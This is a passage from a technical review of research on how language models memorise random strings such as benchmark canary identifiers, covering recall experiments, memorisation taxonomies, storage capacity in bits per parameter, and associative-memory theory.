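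Shuffled passages were harder to recall than ordinary ones, even though their odd sequences of tokens are unmistakable cues. This suggests that knowledge of English helps with ordinary passages. But later checkpoints also recited longer stretches of shuffled text, where knowing English helps little. Huang and colleagues suggest that random material in the training data, such as web addresses and identifiers, teaches models a general way to store arbitrary text. This is a conjecture, but it fits Speicher and colleagues' finding that Pythia-1B got better at memorising random strings with practice.

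Shuffled prose is an imperfect substitute for a canary, and is probably harder to memorise per token. Even when the set of tokens is given, specifying the order of 256 different tokens takes $\log_2 256! \approx 1{,}684$ bits, or 6.6 bits per token, compared with 4 bits for a random hexadecimal digit.

### Swapping activations within and between models

Huang and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt matter by letting a model begin reciting a passage, then replacing the residual stream at one prompt token in one layer with the vector from unrelated text. If the next memorised token depends on the original vector, the model should get that token wrong.

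Some memorised tokens depended on the prompt in this way, usually through the middle layers. Others stayed the same whichever vector the researchers replaced, and these were more common later in the recitation. Many of them seemed to follow from syntax, as a closing bracket does from an opening one. In text without clear structure, memorised tokens depended on more of the prompt, especially its rarer tokens. The researchers found no single place in the prompt that encoded the whole continuation.

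However, a token that no longer depends on the prompt doesn't necessarily come from general language ability. Once the model has recited ten tokens, they are part of the context, and it may use them to look up the eleventh. A detector for a short run of tokens, of the kind Olah sketched, would produce the same result. This matters most for a random identifier, because syntax cannot explain why the model still recites the later digits.

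The second experiment transplanted activations from the model that had memorised the passages into the control model. The question was whether a layer in the control model, which had never trained on a passage, could do the same work as its counterpart. For an MLP, the researchers computed

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}},$$

where each $p$ is the share of cases in which the control model produces the memorised token. For $p_{\text{none}}$, they transplanted the surrounding activations but left the MLP with its own input. For $p_{\text{in}}$, they also gave it the memorising model's input, and for $p_{\text{out}}$ they transplanted the finished output instead. If the three shares were 10%, 35% and 50%, $R$ would be 25/40, or about 0.63, so the control MLP could do almost two-thirds of the work. They calculated a similar score for attention.

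In the 160-million-parameter model, most layers had an $R$ above 0.5. A few early layers scored only about 0.3, and the researchers think those layers probably store memorised information. The control model also predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens without any transplant, so the researchers left those tokens out of the calculation. Transplants often produced the next memorised token, but almost never the next four.

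These scores are stronger evidence that later layers are reused than that the model has no store of memorised text. A later layer's input has already passed through earlier layers that were trained on the passage. If those layers have retrieved the answer, a later layer that was not trained on the passage only has to pass it on or amplify it. The analysis also pooled ordinary and shuffled passages, so it does not show whether reuse is equally common in both.

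In a simpler experiment, the researchers froze the attention heads and trained the other components. The model could still recite 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as when all its weights could change, but only when the passages appeared often in training. Attention patterns learned from other text can therefore gather most of the information needed for recall, while the MLPs learn the new content. This result is compatible with either a lookup table in the MLPs or a direction for each string.

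### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

If models memorise some text and infer the rest, studies of "memorisation" may be mixing different things. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the 32-extractable sequences in Pythia's training data into three categories:

- **Recitation** is the recall of a sequence with more than five duplicates in the training data, such as a software licence.
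- **Reconstruction** is the completion of a template. The researchers counted only sequences that repeat or that increase by regular steps.
- **Recollection** is everything else, meaning rare text that follows neither kind of template.

Recitation made up most of the memorised text at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of memorised sequences in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion). To test whether the categories were useful, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict which sequences Pythia would memorise. It predicted better when it treated the categories separately, although many of its predictions of recollection were wrong.

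An unpredictable prompt made recitation and recollection more likely, presumably because it is a unique cue. The first half of an identifier is such a cue. A predictable continuation also made memorisation more likely in all three categories, but the second half of an identifier is as unpredictable as its format allows.

The taxonomy classifies memorised text by its content and frequency rather than by the mechanism that recalls it. A canary with five duplicates would count as recollection and one with six as recitation, although the model has the same digits to learn. Five is also not a natural limit for random material. Prashanth and colleagues found that copies beyond the fifth made little difference, but in one of the Hubble models the traces of the planted biographies kept growing up to 64 copies.

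### Testing the categories against attention patterns

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the categories correspond to different behaviour inside Pythia. For each 64-token sequence, they recorded how much each token attended to every earlier one, giving a 64-by-64 grid for each head. They combined the heads in each layer and trained small image classifiers to distinguish the categories using these grids. If two categories involve different attention mechanisms, a classifier should be able to tell them apart.

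The researchers scored each taxonomy by its worst category, using F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Prashanth and colleagues' taxonomy, with non-memorised text as a fourth category, scored 64.7%. Its worst category was recollection, which the classifiers often confused with the others. The best of the 54 taxonomies scored 89.0%. It had three categories: non-memorised text; "guess", for memorised text where the prompt constrains about half of the continuation or more; and "recall", for the remaining memorised text. Three categories are easier to separate than four, but on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 100, the two taxonomies still score 53 and 84.

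Guessed sequences relied on attention in the lower layers, often between repeated text, whereas recalled sequences relied on the highest layers, where each token attended mainly to the few tokens just before it. Attention in the middle layers was more typical of text the model had not memorised. Dentan and colleagues therefore conclude that recall uses language-modelling abilities, but different ones from those behind the model's general performance. This makes "ordinary language modelling" a slightly misleading description of what recall reuses.

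They also claim that the attention patterns for a random canary don't differ meaningfully from those for a licence that appears 50 or 1,000 times. That goes beyond their evidence, since they inserted no canaries and studied only sequences from Pythia's existing training data. Even if the patterns were identical, they would show only which tokens the model attends to, not what it retrieves. It could attend to the previous few tokens in both cases, then use knowledge of legal English to continue the licence and a stored digit to continue the canary. The study left out the MLPs, where such digits might be stored.

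### Near-duplicates also count

Counting only exact copies underestimates how much a model has been trained on a passage. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much altered copies contribute. They generated 100-token canaries with a language model and continued training other models on books that contained each canary once, along with nine altered copies. They then measured how well the models' errors revealed which canaries had been in the training data, and compared this with the results for exact copies. If an altered copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, ten altered copies add as much as six exact ones.

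With GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, the values were:

| Change to each copy | Value relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| Groups of tokens reordered so that 10% of token pairs swap order | about 0.53 |

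The three other models they tested with replaced tokens gave similar results. An earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, also had at least one near-duplicate with at most four replaced tokens. Some of the text Prashanth and colleagues classed as recollection may therefore have had many more effective copies than were counted.

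Shilov and colleagues found that shared tokens mattered much more than shared meaning. A copy with ten random replacements still had a value of 0.54, not far below the 0.65 for plausible replacements. Paraphrases had values of only 0.13 to 0.34, and those that shared more wording with the original had higher values. This is in some tension with Huang and colleagues' argument that memorisation involves abstract states. In one of their examples, a Pythia model still continued the opening of *Harry Potter* correctly when the prompt changed the family's house number or street, but not when it replaced "proud" with "glad". The two findings concern different stages, though, so a model could learn a passage mainly from overlapping tokens and later reproduce it from a prompt with a similar meaning.

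Near-duplicates can also explain how a model recites text that developers thought they had removed. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 sequences that the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had memorised and trained a new model without any exact copies of them. The new model could still complete a significant fraction of them. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reported the effect earlier. Repeated training runs on the same filtered data produced models that could complete similar numbers of sequences, but not the same ones, so chance partly determines which sequences a model can still complete.

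Mosaic memory probably extends to random strings, because the results also held for canaries generated at high temperatures, which contained more unexpected tokens. But in a benchmark canary, most of the variation is probably in the text around the identifier. A notice with another benchmark's identifier helps a model learn the wording of the notice but not the right identifier. A copy with the right identifier split by a line break would help it learn both. If developers removed every copy of the identifier, including damaged ones, a model would have nothing to reconstruct it from.

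### Links to facts the model already knows

A commenter on *Fact Finding* suggested that a model could also reuse what it knows by memorising arbitrary facts through coincidental links to familiar ones. For example, in base64, a standard way of writing data as text, "VA==" stands for the letter T. Someone learning the code could memorise this pair directly, or could notice that VA followed by T spells VAT, the abbreviation for value added tax. Seeing "VA==" would then remind them of value added tax, which would supply the T.

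The commenter wondered whether researchers could extract such mnemonics from a language model. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. Huang and colleagues' results show that recall can share components with other tasks, but they don't identify links of this kind. Researchers could test for mnemonics by training a model on random pairs, only some of which have a familiar link. If the model learned the linked pairs sooner, and lost them when researchers removed the associated fact, that would be good evidence for mnemonics.

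Mnemonics could make an identifier easier to learn, but on average they can't reduce the information a model has to store. Suppose a model has already memorised $2^{20}$ six-digit hexadecimal strings, about a million, from colour codes and other sources. There are $2^{24}$ such strings, so a random six-digit fragment of an identifier has one chance in 16 of being among those memorised. Specifying a memorised string takes 20 bits instead of 24, which saves 4 bits. But the model must also store which fragments refer to memorised strings, and over many random fragments this takes at least as many bits as the references save.

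### Bits left to memorise in prose and in an identifier

English supplies much of the answer when a model recites prose, and it seems to supply none when the model recites random digits. The size of this difference depends on how well the model predicts prose. Assume a loss of 3 bits per token on English it hasn't memorised, equivalent to 2.1 in the natural-log units that researchers usually report. This is an illustrative figure, not a measurement of any particular model. A 32-token passage then leaves

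$$32 \times 3 = 96 \text{ bits}$$

for the model to memorise, compared with 122 bits for a random identifier in the common format. The totals are surprisingly close, and at 3.8 bits per token they would be equal. Much of what models actually memorise is more predictable than this, however. Boilerplate at 1 bit per token would leave only 32 bits.

General ability also helps with the identifier. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that had learned nothing about text would have 15.6 bits of uncertainty per token, or about 500 bits over 32 tokens. Knowledge of English reduces this to 96 bits in the example. Knowledge of the identifier's format reduces it to 122 bits if each digit is one token, because only hexadecimal digits are possible. Speicher and colleagues' models did something similar in their guessing phase.

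The two sequences differ more sharply in how the remaining bits are distributed. In the English passage, 24 easy tokens might carry half a bit each and eight names or unusual words 10.5 bits each, for a total of 96 bits. The model could store information about the eight difficult words and rely on ordinary prediction for most of the others. In the identifier, 30 of the 32 digits carry 4 bits each, one carries 2 and one is fixed by the format, so ordinary prediction can supply almost none of them. A model that hasn't seen the identifier would guess a random digit correctly one time in 16, while Huang and colleagues' control model predicted a quarter of the memorised tokens.

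The difficult words in the English passage raise the same problem as the digits. The model can use grammar to predict that a surname comes next, but not which one, so that information has to come from somewhere in the weights. A canary is unusual mainly because it consists almost entirely of tokens like these. Choosing between surnames may at least involve features that the model uses elsewhere, such as nationality, whereas a choice between the digits 3 and 7 has no meaning beyond the digits themselves.

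### What carries over to canaries

Huang and colleagues tested unlearning, which is further training meant to stop a model from reciting particular passages. One passage contained a 64-digit hexadecimal hash that is random for practical purposes. The same hash marks every Ethereum block with no "uncle" blocks (valid blocks left out of the main chain), so it appears in a vast number of records. The prompt ended with the hash's label and first eight digits. After unlearning, the small GPT-Neo model no longer recited the rest correctly from the original prompt. But when the researchers altered characters in a different hash earlier in the prompt, it produced all 56 remaining digits.

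The digits had clearly stayed in the weights, because knowledge of English can't have reconstructed them. The label and the eight digits, which the researchers left unchanged, are a more plausible cue than the altered characters in the other hash, which carried no meaning that could have triggered the recall. This is only one example from one model, but the recall looks more like a lookup from a short key than like filling gaps in a passage.

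The case for reuse is therefore strong for the request and the format of a canary. It also covers part of the processing of the digits, since existing attention patterns can probably combine the recent digits, and later layers can turn a retrieved vector into the next token. But the control model in such an experiment would have no information about which digit comes next, so that information must come from weight changes made by training on the string. For that step, reuse cannot replace a lookup table or a direction for each string as an explanation. It may still describe how the lookup works, if models have learned a general skill for storing random text, as the improvement on shuffled passages suggests.

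## Whether the toy results carry over to language models

The toy network arranged its training examples in polygons when it had few to learn, and switched to general features when it had many. Whether a language model has data-point features may therefore depend on how much data it trains on relative to its capacity. Researchers can estimate both in bits.

### Memorisation in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate what a model knows about a particular text from what it knows about text in general. They use the link between prediction and compression: if a model gives a text the probability $p$, an ideal code based on that model needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to write the text down. They compare the trained model $\hat\theta$ with a reference model $\theta$, which stands for general knowledge. The unintended memorisation of a text $x$ is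 the number of bits that the trained model saves over the reference:

$$\mathrm{mem}_U(x) = -\log_2 p(x \mid \theta) + \log_2 \max\{p(x \mid \hat\theta),\, p(x \mid \theta)\}.$$

If the reference needs 96 bits to encode a passage of English and the trained model needs 20, the trained model has memorised 76 bits of it. For a random identifier, the reference needs all 122 bits, so a model that recites the identifier with near certainty has memorised 122 bits.

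Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training small models with the GPT-2 architecture on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Models with enough capacity memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. The average was 3.51 with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the bits per weight raised capacity by only 9%.

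These figures are lower bounds, since longer or better training might store more. The amount stored also depends on how often training repeats each sequence. The two largest datasets had 4 and 8 million sequences. At the paper's batch size and number of steps, a model trains on each sequence roughly 500 times with the smaller of the two and 250 times with the larger. The model that Morris and colleagues examined most closely stored about 80% of its usual total on the smaller dataset and 55% on the larger. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), earlier work on synthetic facts found 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and only 1 bit after 100.

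### Why another study found less than one bit

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, needed a capacity estimate for very small transformers to study grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. They adapted the method of Morris and colleagues and found a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter, or 0.830 if they forced the fitted line through the origin.

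The gap has several likely causes, although no experiment has separated them. Song and Ye trained with strong weight decay and with dropout, which randomly switches off a fifth of some activations. Both discourage a network from relying on the exact values of particular weights. They also stopped training once the loss had gone 100 passes without a clear improvement, and measured the final network even if an earlier version had stored more. Their task also differed, as each example was four random tokens followed by one random label of 6.8 bits. The network had to tell the four tokens apart but got no credit for predicting them, whereas the models in the other study could get credit throughout a sequence.

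Size is a less likely cause. Song and Ye's networks had only about 5,500 to 20,700 parameters, but the smallest model in the other study, with 80,000, stored slightly more per parameter than the average. Numerical precision can't explain the gap, because Song and Ye used 32-bit weights, which should have helped a little.

The choice of figure changes how many parameters' worth of storage one 122-bit identifier takes up:

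| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters per identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, rounded | 3.6 | 34 |
| Synthetic facts, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 61 |
| Synthetic facts, 100 exposures | 1 | 122 |
| Song and Ye, lower estimate | 0.785 | 155 |

Even the last figure is tiny beside a model with billions of parameters. However, none of these numbers holds for every transformer. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* fits a curve instead, and finds that the width a transformer needs for perfect memorisation grows only logarithmically with the number of examples. For arbitrary data, this trend must eventually break down, because the information to store grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the number of parameters would grow far more slowly.

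### Far past the peak

Take a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter it can hold

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 28.8 \times 10^9 \text{ bits},$$

or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put the training text of such a model at around 7 terabytes on disk. That looks too low, since it would mean less than half a byte per token, and an English token is usually about four characters long. The raw text is probably closer to 60 terabytes. For a comparison with capacity, though, the relevant quantity is what remains to be memorised after general knowledge has done its work. At the illustrative 3 bits per token from the previous section, that is 45 trillion bits, about 1,600 times what the model can hold. At 1 bit per token it would still be about 520 times.

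Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. Error on new text rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, and fell once the data exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model which can no longer store examples one by one has to share information between them, and that this sharing makes it generalise. On this measure, a large language model is far beyond the peak of double descent, on the side where the toy autoencoder had general features.

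That placement is an extrapolation. The largest model in the capacity experiments had about 20 million parameters, 400 times fewer than the 8 billion in the example. Those models also trained on the same sequences repeatedly, whereas a large language model trains on much of its text only once or a few times and never comes close to fitting all of it exactly.

Song and Ye's main result is that some transformers trained on division modulo a prime number, a task with a compact general solution, generalised straight away although they had ample capacity to memorise the training set. Which solution came first was closely related to which one the network could learn faster, so running out of capacity isn't the only thing that makes a network generalise. A random identifier has no general solution, so learning speed can't make a network generalise in that case.

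In the text experiments, models trained on small sets could complete every training sequence from a 32-token prompt. As the sets grew, the share of sequences they could complete fell until it nearly matched the share for text they had never seen, so the sequences they could still complete were ones that someone with a good knowledge of English might have predicted. If this held for all of a large language model's training text, the model could not recite a canary at all.

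Morris and colleagues found that some sequences did survive in a 20-million-parameter model trained past its capacity. Those with the rarest words were the most memorised. The sequence with the very rarest words was in Japanese, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token. This is plausibly because English text hardly ever uses the Japanese tokens, so training on it does little to overwrite what the model has learned about them. Hexadecimal digits are too common to be protected in this way.

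The example is also less extreme than it sounds. The paper gives the size of the training set as 2¹⁶ sequences in one place and 260,000 in another. If each token carries about 5 bits, the larger set contains 83 million bits, more than the model's capacity of 72 million, while the smaller set wouldn't fill the model. If training was as long as in the experiments on random data, the model also saw each sequence thousands of times, even though the training set contained no duplicates.

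### How a repeated string could survive

A canary needs so few parameters that a model's size alone cannot prevent it from being memorised. At 34 parameters each, a million identifiers would occupy 0.4% of an 8-billion-parameter model. The difficulty is that the rest of the training data competes for the same parameters.

Jermyn's comparison can be restated in bits. Suppose a random string of $b$ bits occurs $R$ times in the training data. Storing it uses $b$ bits of capacity and saves about $b$ bits of error at each occurrence, so each stored bit saves about $R$ bits in total. A password that occurs once is a poor use of capacity when a rule of grammar might save bits in millions of sentences, but an identifier with 1,000 copies saves 1,000 times as much per stored bit as the password. If training filled the model with whatever saved the most per stored bit, the model would store random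 strings that occurred more than some cut-off number of times.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove a result of this kind. Imagine a memory of $B$ bits that has to learn a random output, one of $M$ possibilities, for each of $N$ inputs. Number the inputs from the most to the least frequent, and let $p(x)$ be the frequency of input $x$. Whatever the memory does, its expected error is at least

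$$\log M \sum_{x \ge \lceil B/\log M\rceil} p(x).$$

A memory of this size can hold roughly $B/\log M$ of the associations, and the best choice is to store the most frequent ones.

This would explain how a model can be far past its capacity and still reproduce a canary. The model would behave like the toy autoencoder with 30,000 examples on ordinary text, and like the same network with one example repeated five times on the canary. But this is an inference from toy models and a counting argument, and nobody has measured such a cut-off in a large language model. Training also has no step that compares the trade-offs of storing different texts. The Hubble models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, even though the number of copies was the same.

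The number of repetitions a network needs may also rise as it fills up. Song and Ye measured how many passes their networks took to memorise random labels, and found that it depended mainly on $f$, the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels would occupy:

$$T_{\mathrm{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.11 f}.$$

The formula gives about 15 passes at $f = 0.02$ and about 3,100 at $f = 0.5$. It fits values of $f$ up to 0.51, so it doesn't cover a language model with far more data than capacity. But it agrees with the finding that larger models memorise planted texts after fewer copies, because the same text occupies a smaller fraction of a larger model.

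### A peak in error without any features

Henighan and colleagues interpret the peak in their toy network as the point where it switches from storing examples to learning features. A similar peak in a language model would not by itself show that the model makes the same switch, because the peak also appears in ordinary linear regression, which learns no features (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, *Double Descent Demystified*, 2023).

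For example, suppose the best rule for predicting $y$ from two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is $y = x_1$, and a linear model has to learn the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$.

- **One data point.** The input (1, 0) has the output 1. Many choices of weights fit this, and the usual method picks the smallest, $\beta = (1, 0)$. For a new input (1, 1) it correctly predicts 1.
- **Two data points.** The input (1, 0.1) has the output 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. Only $\beta = (1, 2)$ fits both points exactly. For (1, 1) the model now predicts 3.
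- **Four data points.** The inputs (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the outputs 0.9 and 1.1. No weights fit all four points, and the best compromise predicts about 1.0 for (1, 1).

The error is largest when the number of data points equals the number of weights. At that point $x_2$ has varied by only 0.1 in the training data, so fitting a discrepancy of 0.2 requires a very large weight. The new input then varies ten times as much in the same direction.

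In general, the part of the error that causes the peak is

$$\sum_r \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,(x_{\text{test}} \cdot v_r)(u_r \cdot E).$$

Each $v_r$ is a direction in which the training inputs vary, and $\sigma_r$ measures how much they vary in it. $E$ contains the residuals, the errors that the best possible linear model would still make on the training data, and $u_r \cdot E$ is the part of them that lines up with direction $r$. The sum becomes very large only when the training data barely vary in some direction, the residuals line up with it, and the new input has a large component in it. Schaeffer and colleagues removed each of these conditions in turn, on synthetic data and on three real datasets, and the peak disappeared every time.

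The residuals can be a regular pattern that the model is too simple to represent, rather than random noise. This agrees with Henighan and colleagues' view that compression caused the errors in their autoencoder. It also suggests why stronger weight decay removed their peak. Ridge regression penalises large weights in much the same way, and it stops the model from relying on directions that barely appear in its training data.

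Schaeffer and colleagues also question the contrast between data-point features and generalising features. When a linear model has more weights than data, its prediction is

$$\hat y = x_{\text{test}} \cdot X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} Y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ contains their outputs. The matrix $XX^\top$ records how similar each training example is to each other one. They liken this matrix to data-point features, and $X^\top X$, which records how the input features vary together, to generalising features. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. A prediction built entirely from comparisons with training examples can therefore generalise perfectly well, and very often does.

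The distinction is still useful for random strings, since there is nothing to generalise to. But given the formula, a peak in a transformer's error would be evidence about the amount and variety of the data. It would not show how the transformer stores its strings, including whether it has a direction for each example.

### Networks that memorise arbitrary tables

The toy autoencoder only copies its input, so a network that learns an arbitrary table better represents how a language model recalls a canary.

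*Fact Finding*, from Google DeepMind, mentions experiments that trained networks to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels. The researchers knew everything about the data and could generate as much of it as they liked, but the networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia. They found no internal sparsity, where only a few neurons matter for each pair, and no meaningful intermediate states. They didn't publish the experiments because the results were uniformly negative. It is hard to say how much weight this failure deserves without knowing the sizes of the networks and the tables of pairs.

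*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* describes a similar task in more detail. The network receives two tokens, each with $m$ possible values, adds their vectors and passes the sum through one hidden layer. It must then output the matching bit from a random $m \times m$ table. With fixed random vectors for the tokens, it could learn the whole table once it had about $m^2/2$ parameters, which is where the figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from.

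A hand-built solution for a 3 × 3 table shows what the neurons might be doing:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&0&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix shows that one neuron is active when the first and second tokens are each 1 or 3. The other neuron is active when the first token is 1 or 2 and the second is 2. Each neuron computes an AND of two arbitrary groups, and the network adds the results. The trained network was messier, because its neurons could take any value and it could subtract them as well as add them. The author still thinks it works in essentially the same way, although this account doesn't explain the gap between 1.58 and 2 bits.

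So a network can have a simple overall scheme even if none of its neurons represents a meaningful concept. "The first token is 1 or 3" is a clear description, but 1 and 3 are grouped only because of chance entries in the table.

A third task is closer to the athletes in *Fact Finding*. A network takes a first name and a surname and classifies whether they belong to the same famous person. One hand-built solution for eight athletes uses six neurons. Each neuron responds to four athletes, and each athlete activates a different set of three neurons. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons and passes the threshold of 2.5, while the mismatched "Peyton Ruth" activates only two and falls below it. This scheme needs only 12 neurons for 64 athletes.

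A trained network with six neurons used this method in part, but it also used one that its designers had not expected. It gave each first name an arbitrary score and each surname the opposite score, so a correct pair adds up to zero:

$$\text{Babe } (+1) + \text{Ruth } (-1) = 0, \qquad \text{Peyton } (+2) + \text{Ruth } (-1) = 1.$$

One neuron responds to positive totals and another to negative ones, and both count as evidence against a match. Two neurons are enough for any number of people if no two share a name. The weights store the pairings. With 64 people there are 128 names, each with a weight into both neurons, which makes 256 weights. Specifying the correct pairing takes $\log_2 64! \approx 296$ bits, or a little over 1 bit per weight.

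Looking for a neuron that is active for Babe Ruth, an obvious way to search for data-point features, would miss this second method because the network recognises him when both neurons are inactive. Cancellation gives only a yes or no, though. It might help a language model to recognise a string, but something else would have to supply the particular digits when the model recites an identifier.

### Transformers as associative memories

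Nichani and colleagues offer a theory of how a transformer could store such tables efficiently. It relies on associative memories, which store each pair of a key and a value as a separate term, like the network that Garcia and colleagues built by formula. The simplest is a single matrix,

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top,$$

where $e_x$ is the vector for the key $x$ and $u_{f(x)}$ is the vector for the value that belongs with it. Looking up a key gives the right value plus some interference, and the network picks the value that best matches the result. A $d \times d$ matrix can store about $d^2$ pairs in this way, up to logarithmic factors, although only $d$ keys could be exactly at right angles. This is superposition again, but of associations rather than features.

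In the theory, the memory resembles both a set of directions, one for each item, and a tangled table. Subtracting one pair's term from the sum would remove that pair and even reduce the interference for the others, yet nearly every weight in the matrix contributes to nearly every pair. A researcher who knew the keys could describe the memory in one line, but the weights would look like noise if inspected one at a time. The weights of the idealised polygon network have the same form, with the training examples as keys and evenly spaced points on a circle as values.

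Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found exactly how many pairs a matrix can hold when the keys and values are random. With $n$ pairs and $n$ possible answers, the limit is

$$d^2 = 2n \ln n.$$

A rough argument explains the logarithm. The right answer gets a score of about 1, and each wrong answer gets a random score with a typical size of $\sqrt{n}/d$. The largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times the typical size, and retrieval fails when it reaches 1. Specifying one answer out of $n$ takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so in the limit of large $n$ the matrix holds

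$$\frac{n\log_2 n}{2n\ln n} = \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72 \text{ bits per parameter}.$$

That is close to Song and Ye's figure, probably by coincidence, since their transformers are not single matrices. It is well below 3.6, but a trained transformer can also adjust its key and value vectors and has non-linear layers.

A canary is hard to store as a table in a single matrix. The limit above assumes that every key has a different value, but thousands of different runs of digits may all have to produce a 7. Nichani and colleagues note that capacity can then fall as low as $d$. An MLP works better because its first layer can make overlapping keys more distinct. Nichani and colleagues prove that an MLP can store a number of pairs roughly proportional to its parameter count, and that a one-layer transformer can store a set of random facts in either its attention weights or its MLP. In their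 experiments, small transformers could have less of one and more of the other and still get nearly every fact right. A canary's digits therefore need not be in the MLPs, where researchers tend to look.

The transformers in these experiments also went through something like the guessing phase that Speicher and colleagues saw with random strings. Before they learned which answer belonged to which subject, they gave answers of the right type, such as the capital of some other country. These results don't show that large language models store facts in the same way, and Nichani and colleagues leave that question open.

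### Why the tables look messier than the polygons

If both kinds of network are associative memories, two differences between their tasks may explain why one produced tidy polygons and the other a solution that its author could not fully explain. The sparse examples in the polygon network hardly overlap, so they already make good keys. In the random-bit table, every entry shares its first token with $m - 1$ other entries and its second token with another $m - 1$, so the network has to compute something new from the two tokens together before it can tell the entries apart. The polygon network is also an autoencoder, and copying its input lets it use a single set of weights in both directions, while an arbitrary output needs its own weights.

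The other difference is how much of their capacity the networks use. The polygon network has only two hidden dimensions, but its 10,000 inputs give it 20,000 weights and 10,000 biases. Specifying which ten of 10,000 features are active takes about 111 bits, so five training examples contain around 560 bits, plus some more for the features' strengths. That is only about 0.02 bits per parameter, around a hundredth of what the random-bit network stored per parameter.

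The plain sum of pairs is certain to work for large memories if $d^2$ is more than $8n\ln n$. Barnfield and colleagues lower this threshold to $2n\ln n$ by building most of the matrix with the plain formula and reserving a small block to correct the pairs that the formula gets wrong or almost wrong. Those corrections depend on which pairs interfere with each other. If we take the limiting results at face value, a matrix with $d = 4{,}096$ can store roughly 170,000 pairs with the plain formula and roughly 630,000 with the corrections. A trained network near its capacity might be full of similar corrections, and understanding them would require knowing everything else it had stored.

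It isn't obvious which of these a language model resembles. It trains on hundreds of times more information than it can hold, so one would expect it to be full and its storage messy. But Morris and colleagues point out that language models remain useful when engineers compress their weights to fewer than 2 bits each, which suggests that they may have unused capacity. A widely copied canary might also be stored more cleanly than the average memory, as a repeated example was in the toy autoencoder.

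### Results that would favour either picture

An experiment could vary how full the memory is. Researchers could freeze an open model, add a million new weights, as LoRA does, and train only those weights on random identifiers. If each new weight can store between 0.785 and 3.6 bits, together they could hold about 6,000 to 30,000 identifiers. The researchers could train one version on ten identifiers, another on 1,000 and a third on as many as it could learn.

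If each string has its own direction, removing one string's direction should not affect any other string, whatever the surrounding text. Adding that direction to an unrelated prompt should also make that string's digits more likely.

If the strings are packed like the entries in the random-bit table, removing any one direction should slightly damage many unrelated strings. Different digits of the same string should also depend on different neurons, much as different facts about Michael Jordan did in Pythia. If the directions are clean in the first version but not in the third, the polygons and the tables would both be fair models of recall, at different levels of crowding.

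Failing to find any direction would be harder to interpret, because the keys might be vectors that researchers haven't thought to look for, or the model might recognise a string by cancellation, as the network did with Babe Ruth. The most convincing evidence for the tangled picture would therefore be a positive result, in which a weight change meant for one string also damaged others in proportion to how much their keys overlapped with that string's key.

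## Whether recall can be located inside the network

To recite an identifier, a model has to combine the digits so far, use them to look up the next one and raise that digit's score. The digits follow no pattern, but the model might still carry out these steps in the same few places for every string, which would give recall a structure that researchers could describe. Researchers have found many ways to stop a model from reciting, but it is much harder to tell from their experiments where the recited text is stored.

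### Early searches with conflicting answers

The first searches used image classifiers in which some training images had random wrong labels. A network can reproduce those labels only by memorising them. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) found evidence against the common view that the early layers learn general features and the last few layers memorise. The study reset one layer at a time, froze the others and retrained the reset layer only on correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave the memorised wrong labels with nearly 100% accuracy. Since the reset layer was retrained without the mislabelled images, their labels must have been stored in other layers.

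Maini and colleagues then switched off neurons one at a time until the network changed its answer for a particular image. For memorised images, about five neurons were often enough, far fewer than for correctly labelled ones, but they were scattered across several layers. By changing how the network was trained, the researchers could also choose the location in advance. They reserved a few neurons for each example and activated them only when that example came up in training. Switching off the reserved neurons afterwards reduced accuracy on the wrong labels from 99% to 3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

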